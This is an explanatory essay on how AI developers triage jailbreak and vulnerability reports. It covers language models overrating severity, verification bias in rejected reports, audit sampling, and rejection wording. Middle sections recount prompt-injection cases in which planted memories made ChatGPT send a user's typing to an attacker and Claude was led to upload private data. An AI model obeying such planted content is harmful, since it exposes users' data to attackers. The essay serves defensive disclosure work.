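Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's scale as explicitly modelled on it. An important difference is that a jailbreak's score on Anthropic's scale can fall to zero, whereas the basic CVSS score rates the flaw itself and so stays the same when new hacking tools appear.

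### Why language models overrate severity

A team with a full queue may want a language model to assign severity. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested this in October 2026 on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Each report had a CVSS rating that the company and the researcher had agreed on. Feng and colleagues asked eight language models to score the reports, with up to four prompt styles per model, for a total of 30 set-ups.

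The best set-ups chose the correct severity level for 49.58% of reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been correct for 39.17%. Every set-up rated at least 45% of reports too high, and the worst did so for 91%. Depending on the set-up, between 5% and 42% of ratings were wrong by two levels or more, such as a low-severity flaw rated high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

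The strength of the upward bias varied between set-ups. One scored 47.9% of reports too low and therefore at most 52.1% too high, so its errors were close to balanced. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models, though the reasons for the errors are more likely to still apply.

Feng and colleagues looked for those reasons by studying the models' explanations for four of the reports. They identified three causes:

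- The models treated possible harm as harm that had occurred. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned what this might lead to. The agreed rating recorded no exposure of private data, but every model that gave a usable rating put exposure at the highest level.
- The models confused the amount of damage with its scope. In CVSS, a flaw's scope changes only if the attack crosses into something under a different security authority. The official specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises all of a computer's system files without crossing such a boundary. All eight models said that it did.
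- The models assumed the worst when information was missing. They often remarked that a report was incomplete and then rated it as more severe, although CVSS asks assessors to score only what the evidence supports.

The last cause helps explain why the models almost never gave low ratings. One plausible route to disaster is enough for a high score, but a low score requires a reason to think no such route exists, and reports rarely include such a reason.

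Four reports are too few to show how common each cause is, and the agreed ratings are themselves open to dispute. Feng and colleagues compared them with ratings from the US National Vulnerability Database for three of the original reports and one new one, and the ratings differed for three of the four. The new report described a website that let users change an account's email address without a password. Its rating was 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the database. The higher rating relied on an attacker being able to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, so people appear to make the first of these mistakes too.

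A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave that report 6.1 because it also inferred an account takeover. It gave 4.2 to a structured version that separated the reporter's claims from the observed effect. Feng and colleagues point out that stronger models are better at constructing plausible chains of events, so greater capability alone may not fix this mistake.

Nobody has repeated the study with jailbreak reports, but the same mistakes seem plausible there. The last column of the table lists what a triage tool could record to avoid them.

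| Mistake | How it might appear in a jailbreak report | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm treated as actual harm | "This could help someone build a weapon" counts as if the model had given working instructions | What the transcript contains, separately from what the reporter says could follow |
| Amount of harm confused with scope | One alarming answer leads to a rating of "universal" | How many different requests succeeded |
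| Missing information treated as the worst case | Nobody has tried a weaker model, so the tool assumes a large capability gain | "Unknown" until somebody runs the comparison |

A tool can also rate a finding too low if it considers only what the demonstration showed. In the file-overwriting case, a smaller model that read the structured version scored the finding 4.0, below the agreed rating, because the demonstration had only created a file. Researchers often choose a harmless demonstration on purpose, and someone who reports a jailbreak may black out the dangerous part of the answer. The tool should rate what an attacker could do immediately after using the technique, which lies between the harmless demonstration and the worst imaginable outcome.

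Overrating severity would do more damage in an ordinary inbox than in this study, because half of the study's 240 reports were high or critical. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of serious reports as urgent and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If half of 100 reports are serious, it flags 55, of which 40 (73%) are serious. If only ten are serious, which is closer to curl's experience, it flags 35, of which eight (23%) are serious. The team would then spend most of its time for urgent reports on minor findings, while two of the ten serious ones waited in the ordinary queue.

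Feng and colleagues recommend having the model fill in only the components of a rating and using a formula to calculate the score, since some models reasoned correctly but then miscalculated it. They also recommend sending a report to a person when the model rates it high or critical based on a chain of events, a change of scope or missing information. For jailbreaks, a team can automate more of the work by having a script send the reporter's requests to several weaker models. A specialist could then compare the answers and judge the capability gain without relying on anyone's description of it.

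## Finding and correcting wrong dismissals

When a specialist spends two hours checking a claim and finds nothing, the safety team knows the time was wasted. But it learns that it wrongly dismissed a claim only if the reporter comes back, somebody publishes the technique or an attacker uses it. Most rejected reports get no follow-up, so the team's records make it look more accurate than it is.

### Why the records look too good

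Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 50 describe real vulnerabilities. Triagers pass 200 reports to specialists, including 40 of the real ones, and reject 800, including the other ten. The specialists confirm all 40. The records show 160 wasted checks and no false dismissals, so the team seems to catch every real vulnerability, although it catches only 80%.

The team then tightens its filter and passes only 100 of the next 1,000 reports, including 30 of the 50 real ones. The number of missed vulnerabilities doubles from 10 to 20, but the filter seems to have improved because wasted checks fall from 160 to 70 and the share of checks that confirm a vulnerability rises from 20% to 30%. The only visible warning is that specialists confirmed 30 vulnerabilities, down from 40, and a manager could easily attribute the drop to a quiet month.

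Medical researchers call this verification bias. If only people with a positive result get the definitive test, researchers overestimate the share of real cases that the first test catches, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses prostate cancer screening as its typical example. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if a man's level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

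Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem under the name "selective labels", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two literatures. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes comparing people who apply different standards as a partial remedy. A safety team could randomly assign its reports to two triagers. If the lenient triager's reports yield three confirmed vulnerabilities per hundred and the strict one's yield two, the strict triager is probably missing about one real vulnerability per hundred reports, provided the numbers are large enough to rule out luck. The comparison takes no extra checks, but it can't reveal the real vulnerabilities that both triagers would reject.

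### Checking a sample of rejected reports

To find wrong dismissals, the team has to check some of the reports it has already rejected. Suppose it rejected 3,000 last year, picks 300 at random, and finds that none is real. If 1% of the 3,000 had been real, a sample of 300 would have missed all of them less than 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of reports checked.

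An upper limit of one per cent still allows for 30 real vulnerabilities among the 3,000 reports. The exact limit is 28, because the team has already checked a tenth of the reports. If the sample contains one real report, the best estimate is ten among the 3,000, and the limit rises to about 47.

These limits assume that the second check never misses a real vulnerability. If it detects only 80% of them, finding none in 300 reports is consistent with a true share as high as about 1.2%, or 37 reports. Reports with nothing to run are a bigger problem, because a second reader learns no more from the invented report than the first did. The auditor should write to these reporters again and count those who don't answer as unknown. Counting them as unfounded would bring back the bias that the audit was meant to remove.

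At two hours each, 300 checks take 600 hours. If the audit found nothing, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next rejected report is real at 1 in 302. With the earlier figures of 0.8 for detection and 400 hours for the loss, spending two hours to check that report would avoid only about one hour of loss. The vulnerabilities an audit finds may therefore not justify its time. The better reason to do one is that a faulty filter will keep rejecting real reports until somebody measures it.

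A random sample also uses most of its checks on reports that matter little. The table divides the same 3,000 rejections into three groups and compares two ways to allocate 300 checks among them. Each limit is the largest number of real reports the group could contain, at 95% confidence, if the checks found none.

| Rejected reports | Number | Checked in proportion | Limit | Checked by severity | Limit |
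|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about weapons | 200 | 20 | 26 | 150 | 2 |
| Other jailbreaks with a prompt | 800 | 80 | 27 | 100 | 22 |
| Everything else | 2,000 | 200 | 28 | 50 | 114 |

Suppose a miss does harm equivalent to 4,000 hours in the first group, 400 in the second and 40 in the third. At these limits, the loss is about 116,000 hours with the proportional sample and 21,000 with the other sample, even though the other sample's limits allow for more missed vulnerabilities in total.

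A team that samples unevenly has to weight what it finds. Each real report among the 50 checked in the last group counts as 40 in the estimated total, while each one among the 150 weapons claims checked counts as 1.3. Finding one more or one fewer by chance in the last group therefore changes the total by 40. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* reports a similar weakness in medicine, where the usual corrections are inadequate if a study finds few missed cases. The team should report each group separately and not rely on the combined figure.

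The specialist who repeats the check should not know that someone has already rejected the report. The easiest way to ensure this is to return the sampled reports, unmarked, to the ordinary queue. Monthly audits also help, because the model changes and a technique that worked in January may fail in December.

An easier way to measure how often triagers dismiss real reports is to send them reports the team already knows are real. Peters and Ceci tested journals this way by resubmitting published articles. If a team rewrites 40 confirmed reports and sends them from unfamiliar addresses, and triagers reject six, the estimated rate of false dismissal is 15%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 30%. To learn as much from an audit, the team would have to find dozens of real reports among thousands of rejections. But old reports describe techniques the team already understands. Triagers may do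 well on these and still reject a new kind of attack, so planted reports can't replace the audit.

### Real findings closed as out of scope

An audit mainly finds errors of judgement, where someone weighed the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. A team can also make an error of scope, where it accepts that the effect occurs but wrongly decides that the effect is outside its remit.

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that text in an outside document could make ChatGPT store false memories about a user and draw on them in later conversations. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that OpenAI closed the case as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack altered data in the user's profile, and said he would have liked to know OpenAI's reasoning.

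In June he sent a fuller demonstration, which showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send an attacker everything the user typed from then on, along with the model's replies. OpenAI released a fix in September, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The fix blocked the route used to send out the data, but documents and websites could still plant memories, so the problem he had reported in May remained largely unfixed.

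The first decision was defensible under OpenAI's rules. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* quotes the 2023 version, which excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact". The May report showed a change to stored data, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that met the exception. But OpenAI already knew about the data leak that made the finding more serious. Rehberger had reported it in April 2023, and OpenAI had fixed it only in the web version. A triager who searched for his earlier reports could have asked what a false memory would do in an app that still had the leak.

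OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now accepts attacks that reliably hijack someone's AI agent and leak their data. OpenAI also says that its safety and security teams may pass reports between their two programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one can still reach the right one. Rehberger's June demonstration would probably qualify today if OpenAI counted the Mac app as an agent. Parts of the May report might not, because he described his methods of planting memories through the browsing tool as unreliable.

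Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2025. On 25 October, Rehberger reported that an attacker could make Claude upload a user's private data to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, again calling it a model safety issue. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic confirmed five days later that such flaws were in scope and blamed a process error. SecurityWeek notes that Rehberger had published the attack by then. Anthropic might not have reconsidered a report from a less well-known researcher.

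Reversing the decision did not remove the weakness from Anthropic's other products. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor used the same route to take files from a newer product, as Willison (2026) describes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

In both cases, the label "model safety" seems to have led triagers to treat an attack on a user as a model misbehaving. Rehberger's distinction would have helped: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." A triager can apply it by asking whether one person could use the flaw to harm another. By that test, weapons jailbreaks are security flaws too, although many companies exclude them. The evaluation organisation Transluce classifies flaws by severity, and its disclosure policy treats both universal jailbreaks and ordinary break-ins as security vulnerabilities.

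Scope errors are easier to correct than errors of judgement because the same mistake tends to affect several reports. When a team finds that it closed one report under the wrong label, it can find and reread every other report with that label.

### Reports that nobody answers

In an error of silence, the team makes no decision that anyone could review. For example, Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to SpaceXAI received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI does not appear to have responded publicly, so his is the only account available. The company may have fixed the flaw without writing back, judged the report wrong, or never opened it.

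Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain such silence, because a written record that a company knew of a danger may help people who later sue it. They offer no evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI, and a crowded inbox would explain the silence equally well. If they are right about the incentive, though, hiring more triagers won't be enough to ensure that researchers get a reply.

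Reports can also get lost between departments. On 23 December 2024, the security company Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact so it could report another way to plant memories in ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records an automatic reply that pointed to the bug bounty platform. A week later, OpenAI asked for the technical details of the "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain again that it was reporting a security problem.

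An audit of rejected reports would miss all of these, because nobody had rejected them. The team needs to separately count messages that have had no reply from a person after, say, a week. It can also send a test report to each of its public addresses from an outside account and see where each one ends up. Promising a response time lets outsiders notice failures too. Piao and colleagues surveyed disclosure policies and found service commitments in 65% of those that mention AI and 31% of those that don't.

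### Companies that grade their own flaws

Even a team that answers every report has an interest in the result, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by rubrics that researchers can't see, and that the rubrics differ so much that one company might consider a finding minor when another would rate it most serious.

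In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's claim about its record depended on how it classified one finding. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Mythos, while it classified the finding behind the government's order as potentially "narrow, non-universal". Anthropic had an incentive to understate the severity, but its classification was probably right, so such an incentive does not show that a particular grade is too low. Researchers who report vulnerabilities have an incentive to overstate severity, which is a reason for a third party to settle close cases.

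Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to tell whether a submission meets them. A researcher who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include such cases in published statistics.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports all year and grade them by one standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, made a related proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center, partly because researchers often tell one developer about a flaw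 that affects several.

A clearinghouse could also reduce the bias in each company's records. If one developer rejects a jailbreak and another confirms it, the first has a reason to look again. This is like comparing strict and lenient triagers, but across companies. It is less reliable because a jailbreak may work on only one of the two models.

### The case against appeals and clearinghouses

Appeals can find wrongly rejected reports in less time than a random audit, although the time they take is the most obvious objection to them. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 rejected reports are real, and that half of those 20 reporters appeal, along with a tenth of everyone else. The team receives 308 appeals, of which ten (3.2%) are real. If each review takes two hours, the team spends about 62 hours for every real report it finds through appeals, compared with 300 hours in a random audit.

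But people who are wrong may be just as determined as people who are right. If half of them appeal too, the team receives 1,500 appeals and spends 300 hours for each real report, the same as in the audit. A reporter whose chatbot keeps praising the discovery can produce a new twenty-page appeal every day. A team can allow each reporter one appeal on the existing evidence and consider later ones only if they contain something new to run. This rule would sometimes turn away a person who is right but can't produce anything more, so the team should keep auditing permanently closed cases.

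Secrecy is a harder problem. A detailed rubric for biological weapons could tell an attacker which steps are most difficult, and each independent expert is one more person who has seen a working jailbreak. A clearinghouse would hold unfixed jailbreaks for every major model, making it an attractive target for spies and criminals.

Developers can still publish a good deal. In *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), OpenAI announced that one prompt had to get answers to all ten of its questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Applicants knew the goal without seeing the questions, but they did not know how OpenAI would decide that an answer was good enough. An independent expert would be most useful for making that judgment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, so their proposal doesn't require publishing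 either.

A single clearinghouse could also make false dismissals worse. A reporter who can write to several companies has several chances of a correct decision, but only one if all the companies accept the clearinghouse's decision. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, the companies would also fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would not be entirely independent of them. It would do more good if the companies also reviewed reports themselves.

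Software already has an organisation of this kind in CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It has handled vulnerability reports since 1988 and accepts at least some reports of jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' products. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff also review flaws submitted through FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted.

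### How to word a rejection

A good rejection makes the team's own mistakes easier to find. It should give the reason, describe the evidence that would reopen the case and name someone else who might read the report. A reply to the invented report could say:

> We are closing this report because it contains nothing we can test. We have not found that your claim is false. We will reopen the case if you send the exact text you used, the name of the model, the date and one complete transcript. Further explanation of the theory will not be enough by itself. Please black out any dangerous instructions in the model's answer. You can also send the report to CERT/CC, which reviews reports of AI flaws and can contact several developers at once.

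If a reply asks for the prompt and transcript and the reporter sends them, the team has to run them, and a colleague who audits the case can check whether it did. A vague reply such as "insufficient impact" creates no such obligation, and the reporter is more likely to appeal because they can't tell what was missing.

If the team rejects a report as out of scope, it should quote the rule and say what would bring the finding into scope. OpenAI could have told Rehberger in May 2024 that it would reconsider if a false memory caused a user's data to leave the account. He worked out what demonstration would persuade OpenAI on his own, but a less experienced reporter might have given up. If the team rejects a report after a failed test, it should include the details of that test.

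CERT/CC can't force a developer to fix anything, and referring reporters there will be most useful when a flaw affects several companies or the developer has stopped answering. A non-disclosure agreement may prevent a reporter from contacting CERT/CC, so the developer should give permission for this in the rejection. Teams should not send every hopeless report to CERT/CC, because that would only move the wasted checks to an organisation with fewer people.

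If the evidence arrives and shows that the team was wrong, the team should date the discovery from the original report and pay whatever that report would have earned. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it also promised a kind of retrospective payment, making up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, Pogorelec reported.
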